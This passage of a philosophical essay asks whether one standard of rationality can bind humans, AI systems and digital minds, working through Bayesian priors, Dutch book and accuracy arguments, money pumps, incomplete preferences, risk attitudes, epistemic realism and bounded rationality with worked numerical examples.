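# Can One Standard of Rationality Apply to Minds That Reason Differently?

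## The question and the ideas it depends on

When people call a belief or a choice irrational, they rely on a standard of rationality, which is whatever makes beliefs, inferences and choices rational or irrational. Philosophers have mostly worked out such standards by thinking about human beings, who share a type of brain, many background assumptions and many intuitions (judgements that seem right without an argument). Future artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and human-like minds that run as software, might share few of these. The question is whether one standard could still apply to all these minds.

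The difficulty arises even between two people. Suppose Ruth and Omar spend a day together and see a hundred ravens, all of them black. Ruth expects the next raven to be black, and Omar expects it not to be. They have the same evidence, and neither holds contradictory opinions. Ruth thinks Omar is irrational to ignore a hundred pieces of evidence, while Omar thinks Ruth is irrational to expect such a long run to continue. The case adapts an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a survey of the theory that treats belief as a matter of degree. Most people immediately side with Ruth, but it is hard to say what Omar has done wrong.

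### Credences, priors and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Bayesians build their theory of rational belief on credences, and most of them accept two requirements. First, a reasoner's credences over a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, should sum to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, the reasoner should reduce to zero the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scale up the remaining credences by a common factor until they again sum to 1. The reasoner's credences before taking in the evidence are called the prior.

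Some invented figures show how this works for the ravens. Before the trip, Ruth and Omar each divide their credence among four possibilities:

| Possibility | Ruth before | Ruth after | Omar before | Omar after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hundred black, next one black | 0.20 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.048 |
| First hundred black, next one not | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.20 | 0.952 |
| Some of the first hundred not black, next one black | 0.395 | 0 | 0.395 | 0 |
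| Some of the first hundred not black, next one not | 0.395 | 0 | 0.395 | 0 |

The hundred black ravens eliminate the last two rows. What remains for each of them adds up to 0.21, so each divides the surviving figures by 0.21. Ruth's credence that the next raven will be black rises from 0.595 (the sum of the first and third rows) to 0.952. Omar's falls from 0.405 to 0.048. Bayes' rule gives the same results in a single step. Write H for the hypothesis that the next raven is black, E for the evidence, and Cr(H | E) for the credence in H on the supposition that E is true. Then:

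Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

For Ruth this is 0.336 × 0.595 / 0.21, or 0.952.

The scaling step keeps the ratios between probabilities fixed. Ruth initially thought an unbroken run was twenty times as likely as a run that breaks at the hundred-and-first bird, and she still does. Omar started with the opposite ratio and has kept it. Both possibilities imply that the first hundred ravens are black, so seeing a hundred black ravens doesn't favor either one. Ruth and Omar's disagreement was already in their priors and became apparent only after the day's evidence.

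A gambler with a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain is incoherent. By his own lights, he should pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. He then spends $105 and receives $100, whatever the weather. Nobody can guarantee Omar a loss in this way, because his credences obey the laws of probability. Subjective Bayesians accept every coherent prior, so they must count him as rational. Objective Bayesians add further conditions, for instance that a reasoner should spread credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Their dispute is part of a wider one about permissivism, the view that a body of evidence sometimes supports more than one rational attitude to a claim.

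### Coherence and reasons, belief and choice

Ruth's complaint against Omar differs in kind from the complaint against the gambler. Coherence requirements demand that a mind's beliefs, intentions or preferences fit together, whatever they are about. Substantive requirements demand that beliefs and choices respond to the reasons there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates both. A person who intends to buy groceries today, believes that this means getting on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike is incoherent. A person who believes in astrology may be perfectly coherent, and the objection is that the evidence counts against astrology. Likewise, someone who stakes his life savings on a horse may have no conflict among his attitudes, but there are strong reasons against doing it.

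Critics can agree that someone's beliefs are incoherent while agreeing about little else. Suppose a man believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal would reject the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist the second, but both can see, without knowing what evidence he has, that he should not hold the two together. This makes coherence requirements natural candidates for a standard that applies to very different minds. A critic who could identify an alien's beliefs could find a clash among them without knowing anything of the alien's history. But because such a standard ignores evidence and history, it gives critics no grounds for faulting Omar.

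Philosophers disagree about whether coherence and responsiveness to reasons are two kinds of rationality. John Broome and T. M. Scanlon have reserved the word "rationality" for coherence. Ralph Wedgwood has argued that the two notions are ultimately the same, while Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have tried to explain coherence in terms of reasons. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?* (2021), defend a deep distinction between them. Some of this disagreement is about how to use the word "rationality", but it affects the question of a single standard, because one could hold that every possible mind must be coherent and still doubt that there is any universal fact about which conclusions a hundred black ravens support.

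The contrast between coherence and reasons applies to choices as well as beliefs, but rational choice also depends on what a person wants. Suppose someone offers a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the next raven is black. Under the usual rule for choice, a person weighs the value of each outcome by her credence in it and takes the option with the highest total. Ruth values the ticket at about $95, so she should buy it, while Omar should refuse because he values it at about $5. A third birdwatcher might share Ruth's credences exactly and still rationally refuse, because she hates the anxiety of having money at stake and Ruth does not.

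AI researchers similarly distinguish rational reasoning from rational behaviour. In their survey of the field, *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found no unified definition of a rational agent and noted that researchers more often assess behaviour because it is easier to observe. A single system can be rational in one respect but not the other. For example, a program that learns by trial and error may take random actions to discover which ones work well. A given action can look foolish even though the policy of exploring is a good one.

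### Standards, methods and verdicts

A standard determines what counts as rational. A method is a procedure for meeting the standard, and a verdict is the result of applying the standard to a particular belief or choice. People can easily mistake differences in method or verdict for differences in standard.

Different methods can meet the same standard equally well. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, give the example of two people who both add perfectly but use different algorithms in their heads. They always reach the same sums, and nobody would conclude that arithmetic is different for each of them. Bayes' rule is likewise a standard for the result. It requires credences to change as if the reasoner had ruled out some possibilities and rescaled the credences in the rest, and any process that produces the same credences meets the standard.

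A standard can also be correct but a poor guide to what to do next. Everyone has some conflicting credences that they have not noticed. Many Bayesians reply that coherence describes how a person's credences ought to be, and that what she ought to do about them is a separate question. Trying to find every inconsistency, however much effort it took, would be absurd. So a person can fall short of the standard and still manage her opinions sensibly.

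Verdicts can differ under one standard for at least three reasons. One is that people have different evidence. In an example of Broome's, Lois has a piece of fish that contains salmonella, but she has no way of knowing this, so she is not irrational to eat it. A friend who has seen the laboratory report would be irrational to eat it. Both fall under the same requirement to respond to the reasons their evidence makes available. Another reason is that people have different goals, as the anxious birdwatcher shows.

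Abilities are the hardest of the three to place. In 1915 Albert Einstein worked out that his new theory of gravity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had recorded at least fifty years earlier. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had made no new observation. A colleague with the same data who could not manage the derivation would not have had this reason for confidence. If the standard is to respond well to what one has been able to work out, then the same standard supports different levels of confidence for Einstein and his colleague. The orthodox Bayesian requirements are stricter. They require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including truths about what a theory implies, so by that measure the colleague fell short, and so did Einstein until he did the calculation. There is less to argue about with choices. A mind that can finish a calculation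 before the deadline should perhaps calculate, and a slower one should use a rule of thumb, and both would be taking the best option open to them.

### How artificial and digital minds could differ from human ones

A digital person is a hypothetical human-like mind that runs as software. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, a 2021 blog post on Cold Takes, describes one as a simulation of a particular person that reacts to everything just as that person would. If the technology existed, operators could copy digital people and run them at different speeds. Karnofsky expected a copy to think just like the original at first, then diverge as its experiences and style of thinking changed. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers a wider range of minds, of which biological minds are only a small part. The paper is about what people would owe to such minds,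 but several of the differences it describes are also relevant to reasoning.

Some of these differences don't prevent a single standard from applying. A mind made of silicon that reaches the same conclusions from the same evidence as a mind made of neurons is like the person who adds by another algorithm. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. Speed alone would change how much they could work out before acting, and so which options they had, but it wouldn't obviously change what made an option the best.

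Differences in goals mostly don't threaten a single standard either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose designers gave it only a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone press a certain red button at least once. If choosing rationally means serving one's goals well given one's beliefs, the same rule applies to that mind as to anyone. The red button raises a problem only if some goals are irrational in themselves. Confusion about goals can also lead people to call a mind irrational when it isn't. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggested that language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text, had looked irrational in studies from 2023 and 2024 because people were judging them by measures that differed from the goals of their training.

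Limits on memory and computing power cause more trouble for a single standard. The Bayesian requirements include having credences of unlimited precision that fit together exactly, and being certain of every logical truth. No human or finite machine can meet them. One can treat them as an ideal that all minds fall short of to different degrees, or conclude that a standard nobody can meet is wrong and that each kind of mind needs a standard suited to its abilities.

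Differences in priors threaten a universal standard more directly. People whose starting assumptions resemble Omar's are rare, perhaps because evolution and upbringing have given most humans assumptions closer to Ruth's. A mind with a different origin need not share them. It might process evidence without error and still draw conclusions that every human would find mad, and a universal standard could fault it only by requiring more than coherence.

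Different intuitions would make it harder to find out what the standard is. Philosophers commonly use reflective equilibrium, in which they test a proposed principle against their judgements about cases and adjust each until they agree. A community of Omars could follow this procedure just as carefully and reach different principles. One community may simply be mistaken, so the disagreement need not mean there are two standards. But if intuitions help determine what rationality is, different intuitions could mean that there is no single standard.

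Copying and resetting raise problems for particular rules. Under Bayes' rule, a credence of 1 can never fall. In one example, the guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller comes through the mountains (heads) or by sea (tails). If she comes by sea, they will then replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains. She knows all this. The coin lands heads, and while she walks through the mountains she is certain that she is there. On arrival she has a true memory of mountains, but she would have the same memory if she had come by sea, so her credence that she came through the mountains drops from 1 to 0.5. Nothing has damaged her memory, and the drop seems reasonable, yet it breaks the rule. A digital person whose operators could edit or restore its memory could face such situations routinely.

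The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a repair that Michael Titelbaum proposed in 2013. If two possibilities fit everything a reasoner is certain of at two different times, the ratio between her credences in them should be the same at both times. The traveller is certain of the same things on arrival as before the toss, so she should return to 0.5. Humans already need an amendment like this, because they forget things such as what they had for dinner a year ago. Resets therefore seem to be a reason to state the standard more carefully, and they give little support to a separate standard for software. Copies raise the further problem of what credence a mind should have about which copy it is.

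### Three questions and four positions

Three questions follow. The first is whether there is one standard of rationality for all reasoners. The second is what could justify preferring one way of reasoning to another, where a way of reasoning means the rules and habits by which a mind goes from evidence to belief and from belief to choice. Ruth can defend hers by pointing out that past runs have usually continued, but that argument relies on the habit Omar rejects. The third is when a reasoner should defer, that is, adopt another's judgement in place of its own, wholly or in part. Greco and Hedden (2016) argue in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* that one purpose of calling beliefs rational is to guide people in deciding whose opinions to adopt. If so, disputes about which minds are rational are partly about which minds to trust.

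There are four main positions on whether there is one standard. Universalists hold that a single standard binds every reasoner, whatever its abilities, though they can disagree about how many priors it allows. Others hold that the standard varies with a mind's capacities, such as its memory, speed and means of representation. Epistemic relativists hold that beliefs are justified only relative to a way of reasoning, and that no way of reasoning is correct absolutely. This goes further than the permissivism of Titelbaum and Kopec, who think that several ways of reasoning are fully rational, which allows that others are not. The fourth position is that anything able to reason must share the basic standard, because a being that violated it in all its reasoning would have no beliefs to assess. Its defenders can accept that Omar exists, since he agrees with Ruth about nearly everything except the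 next raven, and still deny that any mind could differ from hers that way about everything.

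## The case for one standard that binds every reasoner

The most precise arguments for universalism are about coherence. Each is meant to show that a particular conflict among a reasoner's attitudes is bad by the reasoner's own standards, whatever the reasoner's intuitions or goals.

### Bets that lose in any weather

The gambler with credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain was willing to accept a set of bets that was sure to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Likewise, a man with a credence of 0.6 in each outcome would think 60 cents a fair price for a $1 ticket on either, so he would pay $1.20 for both tickets and get back $1. With a credence of 0.4 in each, he would sell both tickets to a bookmaker for 80 cents and then owe the bookmaker $1.

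The example illustrates a general theorem. Anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability can be offered a set of bets at those prices that guarantees a loss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, the argument also needs the converse, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955. If a person's prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Without this result, obeying those laws might leave people just as exposed to a guaranteed loss.

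The theorem alone does not show that the man is irrational. He can refuse to bet, and he may never meet a bookmaker. He could even profit from his credences, since selling both tickets at his own fair prices would earn him a sure 20 cents. Alan Hájek, who pressed this last objection, also answered it. People should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, so a coherent person would buy both tickets at 40 cents each and also make a sure 20 cents. Incoherent people therefore differ not in their chance of a sure gain but in being exposed to a sure loss.

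Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, treated incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. The two tickets together are equivalent to a dollar, but the man values them at $1.20 when he prices them separately and at $1 when he considers them as a pair. On this reading, he is at fault even if he never gambles, and so is a mind with no interest in money, as long as it values something. However, the reading assumes that a package is worth the sum of its parts and that a credence determines what a bet is worth.

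Credence and betting price can differ. Suppose someone has to post a price for a bet that pays $1 if a statement is true, and she knows that the statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which. Any price between 0 and $1 exposes her to a sure loss, while a blind guess of 0 or $1 might avoid it. Yet given what she knows, a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty either way.

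### Credences that are less accurate in any weather

Another argument for the same conclusion does without bets. It starts from the idea that a credence in a true claim is better the closer it is to 1, and a credence in a false claim is better the closer it is to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out a popular way of measuring this, the Brier score, which squares the gap between each credence and its ideal value and adds up the squares. Treated as a penalty, a lower score is better:

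| Credence in rain, in no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate than 0.6 and 0.6 in every possible outcome. The man can know this without looking at the sky, so if he cares about accuracy he has no reason to keep the credences he has. By contrast, someone with coherent credences of 0.6 and 0.4 is less accurate than someone at 0.5 and 0.5 if it stays dry, but more accurate if it rains. In general, for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in all possible circumstances, and no coherent set has an alternative that is at least as accurate in all circumstances and more accurate in some.

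The result depends on how one measures accuracy. If the penalty were the plain distance from the ideal instead of its square, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would score 1.0 whether or not it rained, as would 0.5 and 0.5, and the argument would fail. Its defenders require a measure by which anyone with coherent credences expects her own to score better than any others. Plain distance fails this test. A woman who is 70 per cent confident of rain would expect a penalty of 0.42 for that credence but only 0.30 if she were certain of rain, so she could lower her expected penalty by becoming certain without any new evidence.

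James Joyce defended the requirement in 2009 by arguing that any coherent credences could be the uniquely rational response to some body of evidence, and that a good measure should not then permit a person to drop them for others. Hájek has criticised this defence and Richard Pettigrew has supported it. The defence seems to rely on an assumption about what evidence supports, which weakens the claim that coherence can be established before settling questions about evidence.

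Ben Levinstein has raised a different problem, that the importance of a truth can depend on how the world turns out. The accuracy of a woman's beliefs about a man's well-being will matter much more if she falls in love with him than if she never meets him. Levinstein showed that the argument for coherence fails if the measure accounts for this.

Pursuing accuracy can also conflict with following the evidence. Suppose a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 0.2, and a woman has a credence of 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. Her credences add up to 0.9, so some coherent pairs would be more accurate whether or not it rains, but all of them put rain at about 0.25. The pair that the forecast supports, 0.2 and 0.8, would have an inaccuracy penalty of 1.28 if it rained, compared with 1.13 for her current credences. Easwaran and Fitelson raised worries of this kind in 2012, and Meacham has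 challenged attempts by Pettigrew and Joyce to derive the rules about evidence from accuracy alone. The woman should presumably move to 0.2 and 0.8, but not because doing so is guaranteed to make her more accurate.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The corresponding argument about choice is the money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in those comparisons she prefers less sugar for her health. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

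If she has a cup with one lump, a dealer can offer her three lumps in exchange, then two, then one again for a penny. If she prefers one lump to two enough to pay a penny, she accepts each offer and ends up with one lump again and a penny less. But this works only if she doesn't look ahead. If she knows the whole sequence, she can see that swapping three lumps for two will lead her to pay for one. She prefers three lumps to that, so she stops at three and loses no money.

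Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, addressed this defence. In the version that Gustafsson's book calls the Upfront Money Pump, the woman again has a one-lump cup, and the dealer tells her in advance what he will offer:

1. She can pay a penny to keep her cup, and the dealing ends.
2. If she refuses, she can swap her cup for two lumps, and the dealing ends.
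3. If she refuses that too, she can swap her cup for three lumps.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take three lumps because she prefers three to one. At the middle offer, then, she would be choosing between two lumps and three, and she would take two. So at the start she is choosing between one lump less a penny and two lumps, and she pays the penny. Yet she could have kept her cup without paying by refusing every offer. Because paying ends the dealing at once, the argument doesn't have to assume that she would still trust her own rationality after making an irrational choice.

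Gustafsson states the argument's assumptions. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. The second is that if a set of preferences would force someone into an irrational choice in some possible situation, the preferences are irrational everywhere, even if no dealer ever appears. This second assumption is why the argument applies to every mind, however safe its surroundings. A further assumption, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether an option is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on options the person has already passed up.

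*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects to this last assumption. The coffee drinker could resolve at the start to refuse all three offers and then do so. Gustafsson rejects such resolute choice, and it does have a drawback, since the coffee drinker escapes the pump only by keeping one lump at the last offer, when she prefers three.

Applying the requirement to an unfamiliar mind would also take care. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences need not form a cycle. He may mind staying at home only when the alternative is mountaineering, because then it would be cowardly, and staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home without being one. If people could always draw such distinctions, no sequence of choices would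 ever count against anyone. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only when a rational person is permitted to care about the difference. To apply this to an alien, a critic would need a view about which differences a rational alien may care about, and that goes beyond the structure of its preferences.

### Incomplete preferences

Defenders of the formal case usually want to go beyond banning cycles and establish expected utility theory, the usual rule for choice with each outcome's value expressed as a number called its utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences fit this rule exactly when they satisfy four conditions. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as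 much as C. Independence requires the agent to keep a preference between two options when both are combined with the same chance of the same third outcome. Continuity rules out certain infinitely strong preferences.

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse for it than another it could have followed. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book theorems are, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but its proof assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap, but they need substantive assumptions and so are not theorems.

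Thornley's main target is completeness. A woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, even if someone added a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg, so Thornley, like Gustafsson, says that she has a preferential gap. A dealer could let her swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg less a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they leave her with something she likes less than what she started with.

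But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg for the album, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows what is coming and can reason backwards, this policy protects her from every money pump of this kind and never requires her to act against a preference. The same policy would save the coffee drinker's penny, but it would make her keep one lump at the last offer when she prefers three.

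Gustafsson's separability assumption rules out the policy, because under the policy the woman's past affects what she may choose now. He also argues that if a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational, since people can act only at particular moments. But under the policy, the second swap is such a choice. The disagreement is about whether the egg she gave up can be a reason against that swap, and it is hard to see why it could not be one for any rational mind.

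Other readers objected to the title of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*. Some pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern result is a coherence theorem in a looser sense, because it connects plausible conditions on preferences with a single form of behaviour. One commenter thought the post was wrong and said it needed a more compelling case against completeness. The looser use of the term is reasonable, but it doesn't restore the stronger claim, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can fail to maximise expected utility and still avoid inferior strategies. The post's conclusion is also narrower than its title might suggest, because Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't rely on completeness, though his arguments for transitivity and independence do. A universalist could give up completeness and still hold that every rational agent must avoid cycles.

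### Attitudes to risk

Independence faces a famous counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. Each row below is a gamble, and the columns give the chance of each prize:

| Gamble | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| Small chance of one million | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Small chance of five million | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Many people prefer the certain million to the mixed gamble, and also prefer the small chance of five million to the small chance of one million. Under expected utility theory, no assignment of utilities is consistent with both preferences. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both gambles, and without that column the two pairs are identical.

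In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends people who choose this way. Her rule starts with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square the probability. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2. The certain million is then worth 1, and the mixed gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1, or 0.9901. The small chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1, or 0.0121, and the small chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2, or 0.02. Buchak's rule therefore counts both of the common preferences as rational.

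Gustafsson replies that such preferences are open to exploitation. With the figures above, for example, a woman holds the certain million, and a dealer says he will draw a number. If it falls in the 11 per cent covered by the first two columns, he will offer to swap her million for a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. She would accept, because that chance is worth (10/11)² × 2 to her, or about 1.65. Unless she acts before the draw, she therefore effectively holds the mixed gamble, which is worth 0.9901 to her, less than the certain million. She will pay a small fee to cancel the offer, although she could keep her million for free by declining the swap later.

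A defender of Buchak could answer that the woman should judge whole plans and then stick to the best one. She would keep the million without paying, but once the number had been drawn, she would have to turn down a swap she wanted by then. The dispute is then about separability again, although this time sticking to the plan goes against a preference, as it did for the coffee drinker. In any case, Buchak's theory is a mild challenge to universalism, because she applies one rule to all agents and only adds each agent's attitude to risk as an input, alongside credences and desires.

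### What a coherent reasoner may still believe

Suppose a man has a credence of 0.99 that a secret committee fakes every observation of space. Whatever astronomers publish, he thinks the committee would have published the same thing. He considers a new photograph of Mars equally likely whether or not the committee exists, so Bayes' rule leaves his credence at 0.99. No bookmaker can guarantee him a loss. His credences in the two possibilities receive an accuracy penalty of 1.96 out of a possible 2 if the committee doesn't exist, but almost no penalty if it does, so no other credences are more accurate in both cases. His preferences can also be free of cycles.

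The man passes every formal test for the same reason that Omar does. The arguments concern whether a reasoner's attitudes fit together, or whether some alternative would be better in every possible circumstance, and a reasoner can meet both standards while being badly wrong about which circumstances are likely. Under certain conditions, reasoners who start with different priors will eventually agree if they share evidence, but one of them can still hold an absurd view today. A requirement of coherence alone therefore rules out very few of the beliefs that people most want to call irrational.

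### Facts about what anyone has reason to believe

Many universalists therefore add substantive requirements. They think there are facts about what a body of evidence gives anyone reason to believe, whatever that person's habits, intuitions or goals. If Omar has seen a hundred ravens and all were black, he has a reason to expect the next one to be black, even if nothing in his way of reasoning would lead him to recognize that reason. Philosophers call this view realism about epistemic reasons. Someone who holds it can still accept that some bodies of evidence permit a range of credences.

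Critics find such facts mysterious. They ask what could make it true that someone ought to believe something regardless of what he wants or accepts, and how anyone could detect it. Philosophers have long raised the same questions about moral facts. In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo used this parallel to argue that if moral facts don't exist, then epistemic facts, such as the fact that someone's belief is unjustified, don't exist either. He argued that the main objections to moral facts apply equally to epistemic facts. Both would give people reasons whatever their desires, both are hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world, and people disagree persistently about both. Cuneo held that epistemic facts do exist, and concluded that moral facts do too.

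Cuneo also had an answer for critics who would rather give up epistemic facts. If there are no reasons to believe anything, then there is no reason to believe the critics' own conclusion, and someone who ignores their argument makes no mistake. This makes their position hard to argue for, but it doesn't show that the position is false, because a claim can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it.

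The main reply is that the parallel fails. Chris Heathwood has argued that epistemic facts may be ordinary descriptive facts in a way that moral facts are not. Calling a belief justified might just mean that it is likely to be true given the person's evidence, which involves no mysterious authority. This reply weakens Cuneo's case for moral facts more than it weakens the case for a universal standard for belief. It depends on a similar standard itself, because "likely given the evidence" can't just mean likely by the believer's own priors. Otherwise, Omar could say that his expectation about the next raven is justified. Anyone who accepts the reply still has to explain what determines the correct degree of support.

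Cuneo's argument can also run in reverse, because a person who accepts the parallel and is confident that moral facts don't exist has grounds to doubt epistemic facts as well. Sharon Street's argument that evolution shaped human judgements about reasons gives further grounds to doubt realism. Cuneo's argument is therefore strongest against people who reject moral facts but take for granted that some beliefs are simply unreasonable.

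### Ngo's "Realism about rationality"

In AI safety, "realism" about rationality refers to a different claim. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that maps the dispute, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase in September 2018. He used it for a mindset in which intelligence and reasoning are more like momentum in physics than like fitness in biology. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation, whereas biologists find fitness indispensable but have no simple formula for calculating an organism's fitness from more basic traits.

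Ngo listed several ideas that seem natural to people with this mindset, including that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general and that there is an ideal decision theory. Two others are that particular evidence makes one credence objectively correct, even for a reasoner with limited computing power, and that contradictory preferences are really bad even when they lead to no harm. He didn't claim that all of these were false, but he was sceptical of the mindset because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks is messy.

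Some critics rejected the comparison with fitness. They pointed out that biologists do study evolution mathematically, and that the theory of how organisms evolve can be simple even when particular organisms are messy. The same might be true of intelligence and brains. One reader who had come to agree with Ngo answered that better algorithms tend to be more complicated. For example, the schoolbook way to multiply two square tables of numbers takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of their width. Methods that reduce the exponent from 3 to about 2.8 are more complex, and those that reduce it to about 2.4 are far more complex still.

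Abram Demski, who worked on theories of ideal agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the word "realism" unclear. He said that giving up realism about rationality would not much change his view of whether such research was important. Ngo replied that he had conflated understanding how something functions with understanding its nature. By 2020, Ngo preferred to describe the core disagreement as being about how much people can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems they are actually worried about.

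Rohin Shah doubted instead that having a neat theory of rationality would help people make AI safe. In the wiki page's reconstruction of his argument, mathematical theories of rationality will always be imprecise, and it is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things several levels of abstraction above it, as real AI systems would be. The page contrasts this with Ngo's original essay, in which Ngo doubted that there was a neat theory to find.

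Most of this debate is about whether intelligence has a simple and useful theory, which is a separate question from whether one standard of rationality is correct. In chess, for example, every position has a correct verdict (a win for one side or a draw, with best play), and it is the same for a child, a grandmaster and a computer. Yet there may be no simple theory of how to find good moves, and strong players may search for them in very different ways. A simple theory of intelligence could also be true without a universal standard for belief. A short formula might describe how any mind combines its priors with new evidence, and it would describe Ruth and Omar equally well without favouring either. Of the ideas on Ngo's list, the one about an objectively correct credence is closest to what universalists claim, and someone could accept it while agreeing with him that minds are a mess.

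## The case for a standard that varies with a mind's capacities

Coherence requirements make no allowance for what a reasoner can work out. In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good noticed an awkward consequence. Suppose someone offers a woman a bet on the millionth digit of π. That digit is 5 (counting the initial 3), and this follows from the definition of π, so a perfectly coherent woman would be certain of it and stake any sum on it. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, retells the example and grants that the demand for certainty has some force, since what she already knows implies the answer. But if she hasn't computed the digit, she would be reckless to bet her house on 5. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that the standard for her should depend on what she can compute.

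### Why no finite mind can meet the ideal

Even a computer with unlimited memory could not give every arithmetical truth a credence of 1 and every falsehood a credence of 0, because no algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic, as logicians proved in the 1930s.

Choosing an action is also difficult because the world changes while an agent deliberates. A perfectly rational agent would take the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, but working out which action that is takes time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper on the foundations of AI, gives the example of a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. The program would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose on time.

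Icard notes that people use "bounded rationality" both for falling short of the ideal and for meeting a separate standard that takes limits into account. In the first sense, the woman who is 10 per cent confident in each possible digit is excusably irrational, and in the second she may be fully rational.

### Simon, Good and Gigerenzer

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon did most to make the second idea influential. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with an account of rational behaviour that real organisms could manage with the information and computing abilities they have. He suggested that part of the environment may lie inside the organism. On this view, a poor memory, like bad weather, is one of the conditions under which a person has to act.

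Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes a woman booking a hotel for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and breakfast, and she books the first one that qualifies. This saves effort, but it can lead her to reject a superb $100 room six miles away and later book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. Simon addressed this kind of problem by assessing the procedure, and called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

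Good called ordinary maximising of expected utility "type I" rationality, and maximising that also accounts for the time and effort of deliberation "type II". In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes a related piece of Bayesian lore, sometimes named after Good, that a rational person never refuses free information. When information or thought takes time, effort or money, she has to weigh that against how much it would improve her decision.

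The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer put more emphasis on the environment. His programme, ecological rationality, studies which simple rules work well in which environments. One such rule, Take-the-Best, compares two options on the most informative clue that separates them and ignores the rest. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that such rules can predict more accurately than complex methods, and with less effort. A formula with many adjustable weights can fit coincidences in a small set of examples and then do badly on new ones. A simpler rule is less prone to this error.

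If so, a simple rule can be the better choice even for a mind with computing power to spare. A Bayesian can accept these findings. An ideal reasoner who used all the evidence could not expect, given her own beliefs, to do worse than Take-the-Best, but a complex method without good starting assumptions is not an ideal reasoner.

### The best program for a given machine

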